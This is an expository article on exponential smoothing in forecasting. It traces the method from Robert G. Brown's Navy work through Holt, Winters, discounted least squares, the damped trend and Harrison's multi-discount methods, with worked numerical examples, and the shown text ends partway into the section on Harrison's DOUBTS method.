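# Exponential smoothing and discounted forecasting, from Robert G. Brown to dynamic linear models

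## What exponential smoothing is and how Brown came to it

Exponential smoothing is a method of forecasting a series of numbers from its past values. The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and, whenever a new observation arrives, moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The estimate is then a weighted average of all the observations so far, with the weights shrinking by a constant factor at each step back in time. Robert G. Brown, an American operations researcher, developed the method for the US Navy and for industry in the 1940s and 1950s, and companies adopted it to predict sales and decide how much stock to hold. Gerbing's teaching text *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* (2024) calls it perhaps the most widely used method for forecasting time series.

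A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, usually taken at equal intervals. The textbook chapter *Time Series and Forecasting* (2002) gives as examples the monthly demand for a product, the number of freshmen who enrol in a university department each year and the daily flow of a river. Most such series have some autocorrelation, which is correlation between a series and its own earlier values. In a monthly series, the autocorrelation at a lag of one month is the ordinary correlation coefficient between each month's figure and the previous month's. At a lag of twelve months, it is the correlation between each month's figure and the figure for the same month a year earlier.

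Autocorrelation makes the recent past more useful for forecasting than the distant past. Suppose a product sells 100 units a month on average and sold 120 this month. If the months are independent, the extra 20 units carry no information about next month. The best forecast is still 100, and the best way to estimate that 100 is a plain average of every month on record. If instead the autocorrelation at one month is 0.8, high months tend to follow high months. The best straight-line forecast is now 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116, and the typical error (its standard deviation) is 0.6 of what it would be if the forecast were always 100. Exponential smoothing gives recent observations more weight without measuring the autocorrelations. This is sensible when the correlation is positive and dies away slowly, but it works poorly for a series that alternates between high and low months, for example.

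The forecast horizon is the number of periods ahead being forecast. For example, a forecast of June's sales made at the end of March has a horizon of three months. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

### One calculation in two forms

Write x(t) for the observation in period t and S(t) for the estimated level at the end of that period. Simple exponential smoothing, the version with no trend and no season, is a weighted average of the newest observation and the old level:

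S(t) = αx(t) + (1 − α)S(t−1)

The number α, the smoothing constant, lies between 0 and 1. The level also serves as the forecast. Since S(t−1) was the forecast of x(t), the error in period t is e(t) = x(t) − S(t−1). Multiplying out the weighted average and collecting the terms in α gives

S(t) = S(t−1) + α[x(t) − S(t−1)] = S(t−1) + αe(t)

The new level is the old level plus a fixed share of the latest error. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of research on the method, points out that Brown worked with the weighted average, but that this error-correction form is simpler and gives the same forecasts. It is also easier to justify to a stock clerk. Astrachan and Sherbrooke (1964), in *An Empirical Test of Exponential Smoothing*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, imagined someone who had kept last month's average demand but not the individual figures. If this month's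 demand is above that average, it seems logical to raise the average, by a little if the gap is small and by more if it is large.

Take α = 0.3, a starting level of 100, and observations of 110, 104 and 120.

| Period | Observation | Old level (the forecast) | Error | 0.3 × error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 103 |
| 2 | 104 | 103 | 1 | 0.3 | 103.3 |
| 3 | 120 | 103.3 | 16.7 | 5.01 | 108.31 |

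The forecast for period 4 is 108.31. The forecasts for period 5 and period 50 are the same, because simple smoothing estimates only a level. All three observations lie above the starting level, which might suggest a rising trend. Simple smoothing makes no allowance for a trend, so its forecasts lag behind a series that keeps rising. The trend and seasonal versions exist for that reason.

### Where the weights go

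Each old level contains the level before it. Substituting backwards through the three periods of the example turns the last level into a sum over the data:

S(3) = 0.3 × 120 + 0.21 × 104 + 0.147 × 110 + 0.343 × 100 = 108.31

With α = 0.3, each observation has 0.7 times the weight of the next newer one. An observation k periods old has the weight α(1 − α)^k, and the starting level has the remaining weight, which is (1 − α)^t after t periods. The ratio 1 − α is the discount factor, β. As Astrachan and Sherbrooke remarked, the literal word for weights that fall in steps is "geometric", since "exponential" properly describes the smooth curve through them. With α = 0.3, everything before the ten most recent observations has a combined weight of 0.7^10, or just under 3 percent.

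None of those old observations has to be stored, though, because the last level already contains them in the right proportions. This saving in storage was the method's practical attraction on the computers of 1960. An ordinary moving average over N months adds the newest month and drops the oldest, so it needs all N figures. Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, had in mind firms that forecast tens or even hundreds of thousands of products every month or week, and stressed that "only one number" per product need be kept from one forecast to the next. For 100,000 products, a twelve-month moving average requires 1.2 million stored figures, while simple smoothing requires 100,000.

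How does a given α compare with a moving average of a given length? Astrachan and Sherbrooke matched the two by the average age of the data in them. In an N-month moving average the average age is (N − 1)/2 months, counting the current month as zero. In exponential smoothing it is (1 − α)/α. The two are equal when

α = 2/(N + 1)

so that α = 0.2 corresponds to nine months, α = 0.1 to nineteen, and the 0.3 of the example to a little under six. Matching the variances of the two averages, for independent observations, leads to the same formula. The forecasts themselves still differ, sometimes by a good deal. With α = 0.2, about 13 percent of the weight rests on observations more than nine months back, to which the nine-month average gives no weight at all.

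A large α lets the level follow a real change quickly but also makes it react to random fluctuations; at α = 1 the forecast is just the last observation. A small α keeps the level steadier but makes it slower to respond to real changes. Winters advised a small α where the mean of the series changes slowly and a larger one where it changes fast. The RAND study acknowledged that nobody could find the true best value for a large supply system, because a test on old records shows only which of several constants would have done best on those records, and the next year's records may differ.

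In the example, the starting level still has 34 percent of the weight after three periods, which is more than one might expect. Peter Zehna of the US Naval Postgraduate School criticized Brown's handling of it in *Some Remarks on Exponential Smoothing* (Zehna, 1966). He showed that Brown's early papers and later textbook gave the first observation different weights, and that Brown never stated which starting value the method assumed. If the level starts from zero, as it might for an item with no previous demand, the weights on the actual observations add up to less than one and the forecasts run low. For a series that averages 100, with α = 0.3, the expected level after three periods is only 65.7. Zehna and a colleague named Bessler had proposed rescaling the weights so that they add up to one however short the record is. The problem fades as observations accumulate, so it affects new products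 much more than old ones.

### From depth charges to spare parts

According to Gardner, exponential smoothing began in Brown's work as an operations research analyst for the US Navy in the Second World War. In 1944 the Navy assigned Brown to the antisubmarine effort, where his job was to build a model to track submarines. A destroyer firing depth charges at a moving submarine has to aim ahead of it, and the crew needs an estimate of the submarine's velocity to work out how far ahead (the "lead angle"). A mechanical computer called a ball-disk integrator calculated the velocity and the lead angle from the tracking data. Gardner describes Brown's model as essentially simple exponential smoothing of continuous data.

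The mechanism suits the mathematics rather well. In a ball-disk integrator a ball rests on a spinning disk and turns a roller, faster the further the ball sits from the disk's centre, so that the total turn of the roller is the integral of the ball's distance from the centre over time. Suppose the distance is set by the gap between the observed position x and the current estimate S, and the turn of the roller is fed back as the estimate. The device then solves

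dS/dt = (x − S)/τ

where τ is a time constant fixed by the gearing. This is the error-correction form again, with corrections made continuously instead of once a month. The weight on a past reading falls with its age as e^(−age/τ), a true exponential this time. If readings arrive at intervals of length Δ and hold steady in between, the equation reduces exactly to the monthly recursion, with 1 − α = e^(−Δ/τ).

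The story is probably true, but it reached the forecasting literature late and at second hand. Gardner presented it in 2005 as newly uncovered history, relying on a reference work on operations research that Saul Gass and Carl Harris edited in 2000, more than half a century after the events. Gardner cites no wartime document, so the general outline deserves more confidence than the details.

The next stage has better support. According to Gardner, Brown adapted the method in the early 1950s to data that come in separate periods, extended it to handle trends and seasons, and applied it to the demand for spare parts in Navy stores. The Navy then adopted it throughout its inventory systems during the decade because it needed less data storage than moving averages. Documents from the 1960s confirm the adoption, though not its exact date. Astrachan and Sherbrooke wrote in 1964 that the Navy and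 some industrial firms were already using exponential smoothing, while the Air Force still relied on moving averages. Two years later, Zehna found the method in almost every document on forecasting from the Navy's supply command. The RAND tests also make storage a plausible motive, since the new method was cheaper to run on Air Force parts but not significantly more accurate.

Brown's publications came from his work at Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its staff had worked in or alongside the military's operations research groups during the war, and around 1950 the firm began to offer the same kind of analysis to business. In 1956 Brown presented the work on inventory demand at a conference of the Operations Research Society of America. That year Arthur D. Little also printed his *Exponential Smoothing for Predicting Demand*, a copy of which survives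 in the archive of tobacco-industry documents at the University of California, San Francisco. The title shows that Brown was using the term "exponential smoothing" by 1956, though Zehna thought he had coined it in 1959.

The conference talk grew into Brown's first book, *Statistical Forecasting for Inventory Control* (1959). Brown and Meyer (1961), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Exponential Smoothing*, gave the method a more general basis and described it as "a formalization of the familiar learning process". By then it was reaching ordinary businesses. An IBM manual on stock control, *IMPACT Inventory Management Program and Control Techniques* (1962), describes the common schemes and then has a section headed "A Newer Scheme: Exponential Smoothing". Brown's second book, *Smoothing, Forecasting and Prediction of Discrete Time Series* (1963), set out the general theory. The Navy relied heavily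 on this book. Its supply command paid for a critique by Zehna, who called the book practically the only source on the subject and complained that its central chapter was "replete with errors".

### Holt, and who was first

Charles C. Holt, an economist with an engineering degree, arrived at much the same method at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Gardner states that Holt worked independently of Brown, although the Navy also funded Holt's work, through the logistics branch of the Office of Naval Research. Holt's treatment of trends resembled Brown's, but his treatment of seasonality was entirely different. He reported his results in an April 1957 memorandum, which many people cited but few had seen before the *International Journal of Forecasting* published it as *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004). The accompanying introduction,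 *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004), still found lessons in it for modern practice.

Holt's ideas became known through Peter Winters, also at Carnegie, who tried them on sales of cooking utensils and paint and on the number of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. The version with trend and seasonality is therefore called "Holt-Winters". The two groups soon learned of each other's work. A footnote in Winters's paper cites a 1958 printing of Brown's *Statistical Forecasting*, so only the earlier work, above all Holt's memorandum, can be claimed as independent.

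*Robert G Brown 1923−2013* (2013), a death notice from the International Institute of Forecasters (IIF), calls Brown "the father of exponential smoothing". His documented lead over Holt is short, with a conference talk in 1956 against Holt's memorandum of April 1957, and is long only if the account of 1944 is right. Neither of them invented exponential weights. A simple filter made from a resistor and a capacitor smooths a voltage according to the same equation as the integrator, and signal-processing engineers were using recursive filters of this type in the 1940s. Some histories credit the nineteenth-century French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, but they cite a 1975 signal-processing textbook rather than anything Poisson wrote. Brown's 1956 text, which cited no predecessors, was new in turning a filter into a routine for forecasting demand that needed so little computation it could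 be run for every part in a warehouse.

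## Brown's discounted least squares, step by step

Ordinary least squares fits a curve by minimizing the sum of the squared errors, and an error from five years ago counts as much as one from last month. Brown multiplied each squared error by a power of the discount factor β. The latest error counts in full, the one before it counts β times as much, the one before that β² times, and so on. This is discounted least squares, which statisticians also call exponentially weighted regression. In his 1963 book, Brown built a family of forecasting methods on it under the name general exponential smoothing.

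The simplest curve is a horizontal line at height c. At the end of period t the forecaster chooses c to minimise

[x(t) − c]² + β[x(t−1) − c]² + β²[x(t−2) − c]² + …

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c = [x(t) + βx(t−1) + β²x(t−2) + …] / [1 + β + β² + …]

For a long record the denominator is 1/(1 − β), so an observation k periods old has the weight (1 − β)β^k. These are the weights of simple exponential smoothing with α = 1 − β, so the stock clerk's running average is the solution of a least squares problem.

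For a short record the denominator is smaller, and the best c follows the same error-correction rule with a share that changes over time:

α(t) = (1 − β)/(1 − β^t)

Zehna and Bessler proposed this rescaling, and Luxenberg and Boyd (2024) also use it in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*. With β = 0.7, the share is 1 for the first observation, 0.59 for the second, 0.46 for the third and 0.31 for the tenth, close to its limit of 0.3. The observations 110, 104 and 120 give a level of 112.65, compared with 108.31 when simple smoothing started from an assumed level of 100.

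### From a constant to a curve

Brown's general method follows a trend or seasonal pattern by replacing the constant with a weighted sum of n fitting functions of k, where k is the number of periods from the present and is negative for past periods. The vector of functions is f(k), and the vector of their coefficients, as estimated at the end of period t, is b(t). The forecast for k periods ahead is the sum of each function times its coefficient, or f(k)ᵀb(t). For a straight line, the functions are 1 and k, and the coefficients are the present level and the trend per period.

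Brown restricted the choice of functions. As Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, set out the method, there must be a fixed table of numbers L, the transition matrix, such that

f(k+1) = Lf(k)

In other words, the value of each function one period later must be a weighted sum of the functions' current values, with weights that stay fixed over time. A line qualifies because k + 1 is the sum of k and the constant 1. A quadratic qualifies because (k + 1)² = k² + 2k + 1. An exponential λ^k is multiplied by λ each period. A sine and a cosine of the same period qualify as a pair. For a twelve-month wave, the angle advances 30 degrees each month, so the new sine is 0.866 times the old sine plus 0.5 times the old cosine.

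With this restriction, the forecaster doesn't have to refit the curve to the whole record every month. When a new period begins, every old observation becomes one period older. The transition matrix applies the same shift to the summaries of the data, so the forecaster can discard the original observations.

The derivation takes four steps. Minimising the discounted squares leads to n linear equations, M(t)b(t) = g(t), where

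M(t) = f(0)f(0)ᵀ + βf(−1)f(−1)ᵀ + β²f(−2)f(−2)ᵀ + …

g(t) = f(0)x(t) + βf(−1)x(t−1) + β²f(−2)x(t−2) + …

Since f(−j−1) = L⁻¹f(−j), each sum follows from its own previous value:

M(t) = f(0)f(0)ᵀ + βL⁻¹M(t−1)(L⁻¹)ᵀ

g(t) = f(0)x(t) + βL⁻¹g(t−1)

Now take last period's curve and describe it from the new origin. Its coefficients become Lᵀb(t−1). For a line this means that the old level plus the trend becomes the new level, while the trend stays as it was. Multiplying these coefficients by M(t), and writing e(t) for the error x(t) − f(1)ᵀb(t−1), gives

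M(t)Lᵀb(t−1) = f(0)f(1)ᵀb(t−1) + βL⁻¹g(t−1) = g(t) − f(0)e(t)

Dividing through by M(t) leaves the general recursion:

b(t) = Lᵀb(t−1) + h(t)e(t), with h(t) = M(t)⁻¹f(0)

The forecaster carries the old curve forward one period, then adds to each coefficient its own share of the latest forecast error. The vector of these shares, h(t), is called the gain.

The matrix M(t) contains β and the fitting functions but none of the observations. Each period adds one term to it, at the oldest end of the record, with the factor β^(t−1). Powers of β shrink faster than any polynomial grows, and waves stay within fixed bounds, so for these functions the added terms become negligible, and M(t) and the gain approach constants. For a line with β = 0.7, the shares for level and trend are 0.89 and 0.56 at the third observation, 0.58 and 0.13 at the tenth, and 0.51 and 0.09 in the long run. But a decaying exponential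 grows without limit towards the past, so its gain settles only if β is less than λ². A curve that loses 10 percent a period, for instance, needs a β below 0.81.

Working out the settled gain for the common curves gives the following shares.

| Curve | Fitting functions | Settled gain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 − β |
| Line | 1, k | 1 − β², (1 − β)² |
| Quadratic | 1, k, k² | 1 − β³, 1.5(1 − β)²(1 + β), 0.5(1 − β)³ |
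| Exponential | λ^k | 1 − β/λ² |
| Wave turning through angle ω each period | cos ωk, sin ωk | 1 − β², (1 − β)²/tan ω |

A firm can compute these numbers once and use them for every product with the same curve and β. It can't do this if the forecaster adds outside variables such as price or temperature, because M(t) then depends on the data and the gain keeps changing. Engineers handle that case with recursive least squares, where discounting with the same single factor is called exponential forgetting, as the Banco de Portugal working paper *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting* explains.

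The table also shows that, with n coefficients, the fitted value for the current period moves by a fraction 1 − βⁿ of the latest error. Taking determinants on both sides of the settled equation for M shows that this holds for every mixture of polynomials and waves. At β = 0.9, the fitted value moves by 10 percent of the error for a constant, 19 percent for a line and 27 percent for a quadratic. A curve with more coefficients therefore reacts more strongly to noise unless the forecaster raises β.

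Brown let forecasters choose the curve by eye and, according to Ledolter and Box, recommended a β between 0.7 and 0.9. They could find neither data nor theory to support that range. Their main example was Brown's own treatment of IBM's daily closing share price, a quadratic with β = 0.9. They compared it with a model fitted by Box and Jenkins's methods, whose forecast was nearly the same as the latest price. The mean squared error one day ahead was 187 for the quadratic and 92 for the Box-Jenkins model, and three days ahead it was 378 and 291. The quadratic's one-day errors had an autocorrelation of 0.71, so much of each error could be predicted from the previous one.

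That result is bad for the curve and the β, but not for discounted least squares itself, because a constant with β near zero would have produced nearly the same forecasts as the winning model. Ledolter and Box also looked at Brown's example of "Warmdot" filter sales, to which he had fitted a twelve-month wave. They concluded that the series seemed to be artificial and generated from the model it illustrated.

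### The Brown–Meyer theorem

Brown and Meyer reached polynomial curves in 1961 without any matrices, by smoothing a series more than once. Smooth the observations to get S₁, smooth S₁ in the same way to get S₂, and continue:

Sₙ(t) = αSₙ₋₁(t) + (1 − α)Sₙ(t−1)

Suppose the series is a polynomial of degree N in time plus random noise. According to the theorem, fixed linear combinations of the first N + 1 smoothed series give the least squares estimates of the polynomial's coefficients. A quadratic trend therefore requires storing three numbers per product and running the same short routine three times. Brown and Meyer wrote out the forecasting formulas for a constant, a line and a quadratic.

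The squares being minimised are the discounted ones, a point Zehna credits to a note by D. A. D'Esopo in the same issue of *Operations Research*. Two years later, J. M. Dobbie's letter *A Simple Proof of a Theorem in Exponential Smoothing* stated the result most clearly. A polynomial of degree N or less minimises the discounted squares if and only if smoothing it once, twice and so on, up to N + 1 times, gives the same values as smoothing the data the same number of times.

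The reason is how each smoothing weights past observations. An observation k periods old has weight αβ^k in S₁, α²(k + 1)β^k in S₂, and α³(k + 1)(k + 2)β^k/2 in S₃. Each further smoothing raises the degree of the polynomial multiplying β^k by one. A line fitted by discounted least squares must have errors that sum to zero when weighted by β^k and also when weighted by kβ^k. Errors meet both conditions exactly when smoothing them once and smoothing them twice both give zero. The same argument works for polynomials of any degree.

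The theorem shows algebraically that two methods compute the same curve. It does not establish that sales follow polynomials or that minimising discounted squares leads to accurate forecasts. Zehna objected that the criterion was unconventional, and that adopting it for its convenience amounted to choosing an estimate "by fiat". He also complained that Brown's proof assumed an infinite history of data, while the book used the formulas as if they held from the first month.

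### Double smoothing in numbers

Double smoothing is the case of a straight line. If a series rises by b each period, simple smoothing lags behind it by b times the average age of the data, which is b(1 − α)/α. A second pass lags by the same amount again. The gap between S₁ and S₂ therefore measures the lag, and adding that gap back to S₁ removes it:

level: S(t) = 2S₁(t) − S₂(t)

trend: T(t) = [α/(1 − α)] × [S₁(t) − S₂(t)]

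In error-correction form, with β = 1 − α, the gains for a line in the table above become α(2 − α) for the level and α² for the trend:

S(t) = S(t−1) + T(t−1) + α(2 − α)e(t)

T(t) = T(t−1) + α²e(t)

Here α is the constant used in each pass, and the correction to the level is more than α times the error. With α = 0.3, the level correction is 0.51 times the error and the trend correction is 0.09 times the error. This example starts from a level of 100 and a trend of zero, and uses the same three observations as before.

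| Period | Observation | Forecast | Error | New level | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 105.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 104 | 106.00 | −2.00 | 104.98 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 120 | 105.70 | 14.30 | 112.99 | 2.01 |

Smoothing twice gives the same answer. The first pass ends at 108.31, as it did under simple smoothing, and the second ends at 103.63. The level is twice the first value minus the second, or 112.99, and the slope is 3/7 of the difference between the two values, or 2.01.

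The forecast for period 4 is now 115.0, compared with 108.31 from simple smoothing. Brown's way of computing it is not the only one. Ledolter and Box called his updating "extremely laborious" and obtained identical forecasts from the last few observations and errors, and *An Analysis of General Exponential Smoothing* likewise derived a simpler equivalent system. For double smoothing the shortcut is

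next forecast = 2x(t) − x(t−1) − 2βe(t) + β²e(t−1)

which gives 240 − 104 − 20.02 − 0.98 = 115.0 again.

Starting values cause more trouble here than in simple smoothing. Zehna worked out the exact averages for a series that rises along a line, with both passes starting from the first observation. After t periods the estimated trend averages only

b[1 − β^t − αtβ^t]

For a product whose sales grow by 10 units a month, with α = 0.3, the estimate averages 5.8 after five months and 8.9 after ten. With α = 0.1, it averages only 3.0 after ten months. A stock system that relied on such estimates would keep ordering too little of a growing new product. The error comes from using the settled gain too early, and the changing gain h(t) avoids it. *Extensions of the Fundamental Theorem of Exponential Smoothing* later extended the theorem to records of finite length and removed the need for starting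 values.

### Holt's two constants and the damped trend

Holt gave the level and the trend a smoothing constant each. The level works as before, with the trend added. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in level and the old trend:

T(t) = γ[S(t) − S(t−1)] + (1 − γ)T(t−1)

In error-correction form, as Gardner writes it, Holt's method is

S(t) = S(t−1) + T(t−1) + αe(t)

T(t) = T(t−1) + αγe(t)

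Double smoothing is the special case where α = 1 − β² and γ = (1 − β)/(1 + β). In the worked example, α = 0.51 and γ = 0.18. A forecaster using Brown's version who adjusts the level by half of each error must adjust the trend by about 9 percent of it. Holt's version lets the forecaster choose the trend adjustment separately, so it could be 1 percent or 20 percent.

*Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* (1974) describes Brown's combination as critically damped, an engineering term for the fastest response that does not overshoot. This is right for a change of slope. If a flat series starts to climb steadily, the forecasts of double smoothing approach the new line from below and never cross it. After a sudden jump, however, the forecasts do overshoot. If the series in the example had moved from 100 to 110 and stayed there, the method would have treated part of the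 jump as a trend, and the forecast would have reached 111.0 in the fourth period and 111.9 in the sixth before falling back.

*Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting* calls the comparison of Holt's and Brown's trend methods "long debated". For each popular method, it describes patterns of customer demand for which that method is the best possible, so the better choice depends on how demand behaves.

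Both methods have a weakness at long horizons, since they project the latest trend for ever. From the three observations in the table, double smoothing forecasts 207 for period 50, on the strength of one high figure. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the damped trend in 1985 to deal with this. A third constant φ, usually between 0 and 1, shrinks the trend at every step:

S(t) = S(t−1) + φT(t−1) + αe(t)

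T(t) = φT(t−1) + αγe(t)

forecast for m periods ahead = S(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m)T(t)

With φ = 1 this is Holt's method, and with φ = 0 it is simple smoothing. For values in between, the total forecast growth approaches φ/(1 − φ) times the current trend as the horizon lengthens. At φ = 0.9 the multiple is nine, so a level of 112.99 and a trend of 2.01 give forecasts that flatten out at about 131. Some later versions begin the damping at the second step instead of the first, so two programs can produce different forecasts from the same settings.

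### Winters's seasonal version

Winters added a seasonal factor for each month, the ratio of a typical January or February to the underlying level. He chose ratios because the seasonal swings of most products grow with their sales. With p periods in a year, I for the seasonal factors, and his own letters A, B and C for the three constants, the method is

S(t) = A × x(t)/I(t−p) + (1 − A)[S(t−1) + T(t−1)]

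I(t) = B × x(t)/S(t) + (1 − B)I(t−p)

T(t) = C[S(t) − S(t−1)] + (1 − C)T(t−1)

forecast for m periods ahead = [S(t) + mT(t)] × I(t−p+m)

The first line removes the seasonal effect from the new observation before updating the level. The second compares the observation with the new level to update that month's seasonal factor. A product with monthly data needs fourteen stored numbers: a level, a trend and twelve seasonal factors.

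Each factor changes only once a year, so errors in it persist. If B is 0.5 and one December is abnormally high, half of the excess reappears in the next December's forecast and a quarter in the one after. The 1974 article on the dynamics of smoothing questioned the seasonal updating because it tends to store random noise for long periods.

Winters tested the method on seven years of monthly sales of a cooking utensil, five years of two-monthly sales of one can of paint, and seven years of monthly counts of cellars dug. He used the first three years of each series (two for the paint) to set the starting values. He then went through the remaining years one period at a time, forecasting the next figure before looking at it. For the utensil, he tried all 216 combinations of the three constants in steps of 0.2, then searched around the best one in steps of 0.1.

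He compared his method with the average of the last two periods and with a more serious method, which multiplied the average of the past year by a seasonal factor. The entries below are standard deviations of the forecast errors, in units sold or cellars dug.

| Method | Utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |
| Past year's average × seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
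| Winters, best constants for each series | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Winters, A = 0.2, B = 0.4, C = 0.1 for all | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |

With the best constants, the method beat the stronger rival by 6, 14 and 16 percent on the three series. These margins overstate its advantage, because Winters chose the constants on the same periods he used for scoring. The common set of constants gives a fairer comparison, with margins of 4, 12 and 2 percent, although he chose that set with hindsight too. Three series are too few to show much more than that the method was worth using.

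The search showed that the errors hardly changed near the best constants, so a rough choice was good enough. Far from those values, the errors could be very large. With A = 0.2, B = 0.8 and C = 1, the standard deviation of the errors for the utensil was 20,850, while sales were about 1,500 a month.

### One rate of forgetting for everything

The best constants for the cellars were A = 0.4, B = 0 and C = 0. Winters admitted that this looked strange at first, but explained that the seasonal pattern and trend of cellar digging hardly changed over the years, so revising the first estimates of them gained nothing. The level did change, he said, and needed frequent correction.

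Discounted least squares with a single β cannot behave like that, because it discounts an old observation equally for every purpose. Winters's results allow a rough check on how much this matters. A year-old observation keeps a relative weight of 1 − B in a seasonal factor and (1 − A)ⁿ in the level, where n is the number of periods in a year.

| Series | Weight kept after a year, level | Weight kept after a year, season |
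|---|---|---|
| Utensil | 28% | 50% |
| Paint | 26% | 60% |
| Cellars | 0.2% | 100% |

In all three series, the best forecasts came from discounting the season more slowly than the level. This agrees with the main criticism in Ameen's *Discount Bayesian Models and Forecasting* (1984), which is that Brown's method loses information about trend and season at the same rate, although seasonal information is more durable. Ameen also describes a result that Jeff Harrison published in 1965 on US airline passenger numbers, a series with a strong trend and season and little noise. Brown's method could not bring the mean absolute error below 3 percent on this series because the trend and the season required very different discount factors.

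A level, a trend and a full monthly pattern need thirteen coefficients. By the rule of 1 − βⁿ, at β = 0.9, the top of Brown's recommended range, the fitted value moves by 75 percent of each new error, so the curve follows most of the noise. To reduce that to 10 percent, the forecaster has to raise β to about 0.992. Observations then take seven years to lose half their weight, which suits a stable seasonal pattern but is far too slow for the level of most products. Replacing the full monthly pattern with one or two waves helps if the seasonal pattern is smooth enough.

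The argument for a single factor is that it leaves fewer constants to choose. Gardner counts this as an advantage in large inventory systems, and notes that discounted least squares reduces Holt's method from two constants to one and the damped trend from three to two. With 100,000 products, Winters's method has 300,000 constants to choose and Brown's has 100,000. A search in steps of 0.2 requires 216 trials per product for three constants and six for one. Winters tried an automatic search and judged it too slow to run for each product on the computers of the time. A single factor also rules out the more extreme combinations in Winters's grid.

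But his common set of constants weakens this argument. If one choice of A, B and C serves a large class of products nearly as well as individual choices do, the firm has to set three numbers rather than 300,000. Cheap computing has weakened the argument further. In its favor, Brown's restriction may often reduce accuracy only slightly. Gardner cites a 1989 comparison by Bartolomei and Sweet, who ran general exponential smoothing against two seasonal Holt-Winters methods on 47 series from the forecasting competition that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, and found little difference. The restriction reduces accuracy most for series like the cellars and the airline passengers, where one part of the pattern is stable and another is not. Ameen and Harrison (1984), in *Discount weighted estimation*, called the single-factor method attractive but limited for this reason, and gave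 each part of the model its own factor.

### The same weights with other measures of error

Brown's weights do not have to multiply squared errors. Luxenberg and Boyd define an exponentially weighted moving model as whatever set of parameters θ minimises

ℓ(x(t); θ) + βℓ(x(t−1); θ) + β²ℓ(x(t−2); θ) + …

where the loss ℓ is any convex measure of how badly θ fits an observation. They scale the weights to add up to one, and allow an extra penalty that favours simple models. Squared error with a constant θ gives back the exponentially weighted average. Absolute error gives a weighted median, and a lopsided version of absolute error gives any other percentile, which a firm might want when it has to decide how much safety stock to hold. A logistic loss produces a forecast of the probability of a yes-or-no event.

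Minimizing discounted absolute errors instead of squared errors gives a weighted median, which is less sensitive to outliers than the weighted average. For the observations 110, 104 and 120, with β = 0.7, the weighted average is 112.65 and the weighted median is 110. If a clerk types the last figure as 1,200, the average rises to 606 and the median stays at 110.

Brown's recursion can discard past data because a sum of quadratic functions is another quadratic, with the same number of coefficients however many terms are added. A sum of absolute errors has a corner at every past observation, so no short list of numbers describes it exactly. An exact calculation must keep the whole record and solve a larger problem each period. Luxenberg and Boyd keep a window of recent observations and approximate the loss from everything older with a quadratic. They suggest a window of about one half-life,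 the time an observation takes to lose half its weight. Data older than four half-lives matter so little that almost any approximation will do.

In their tests on simulated data, the approximation closely matched the exact results for three percentiles of a drifting series (half-life of 100 periods) and for a logistic model (half-life of 150). A third test estimated how the daily returns of ten US industry portfolios moved together between 2020 and early 2024. In that test, the form in which the data enter the loss permits an exact recursion, so the total computing time grew in proportion to the length of the record instead of its square.

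Luxenberg and Boyd measured how well the shortcut reproduces the full calculation, and explicitly made no recommendation about when to use such models. Evidence on forecast accuracy comes from older work with the same weights. According to Gardner, Cipra replaced the discounted squares with discounted absolute errors in 1992, and in 2004 Taylor extended the approach to percentiles and tested it on daily sales of 256 supermarket items. One of Taylor's two best methods averaged the forecasts of the median and of the percentiles one third and two thirds of the way up the distribution. The other applied simple smoothing after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the observations. Both were more accurate than a range of standard smoothing methods and the supermarket company's own version.

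## Several discount factors: Harrison, Ameen and discount weighted regression

Jeff Harrison worked on sales forecasting at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In *Short‐Term Sales Forecasting* (Harrison, 1965), he critically reviewed existing methods and concluded that most industrial forecasts should use as few constants as possible. He recommended Brown's method, which has a single constant, for non-seasonal products and developed two methods of his own, with two constants each, for seasonal ones.

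Two years later he calculated that, when demand is not seasonal, using a single constant makes forecasts only slightly less accurate. According to *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting*, the standard error of Brown's trend forecasts one period ahead is at most 1.6 percent higher than that of Holt's. The result assumes a particular model of demand and constants within the usual limits. It also assumes that Holt's two constants are the best possible, found from an infinite record. A real firm has to estimate them from a few years of sales, so it probably gains even less from the second constant.

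A seasonal pattern changes this. A model with a level and a full monthly pattern but no trend has twelve coefficients, which amount to a separate average for each calendar month. If one factor discounts all the squared errors, their sum splits into twelve sums, one for each month, and discounted least squares minimises each separately. The forecast for next January is then an average of past Januaries only. At β = 0.9 the latest January has 72 percent of the weight, and if sales have risen by a third since then, the forecast does not reflect the rise. If the model also has a trend, the other months affect the forecast, but only through the estimated slope.

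Harrison objected that a single discount factor does almost the opposite of what a sensible forecaster would do, which is to estimate the level from the last few months, whichever they are, and the seasonal pattern from many years. The level of sales can change within weeks, while the weather and holidays that produce the seasonal pattern change little from year to year.

### DOUBTS

Harrison's two seasonal methods were called Seatrend and DOUBTS. DOUBTS became the basis of MULDO, the forecasting package ICI used. As Ameen describes it, the forecast has the same form as Winters's, a straight line multiplied by a seasonal factor. The level and trend follow Brown's double smoothing, with a discount factor β₁ of their own.

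The seasonal factor is one plus a sum of waves. After updating the level, DOUBTS divides the new observation by it, compares this ratio with the predicted seasonal factor, and corrects the waves by fractions of the difference. These fractions depend on a second discount factor, β₂. The method therefore has two constants, one fewer than Winters's method. Each observation also updates the whole seasonal pattern, because each wave runs through all twelve months.

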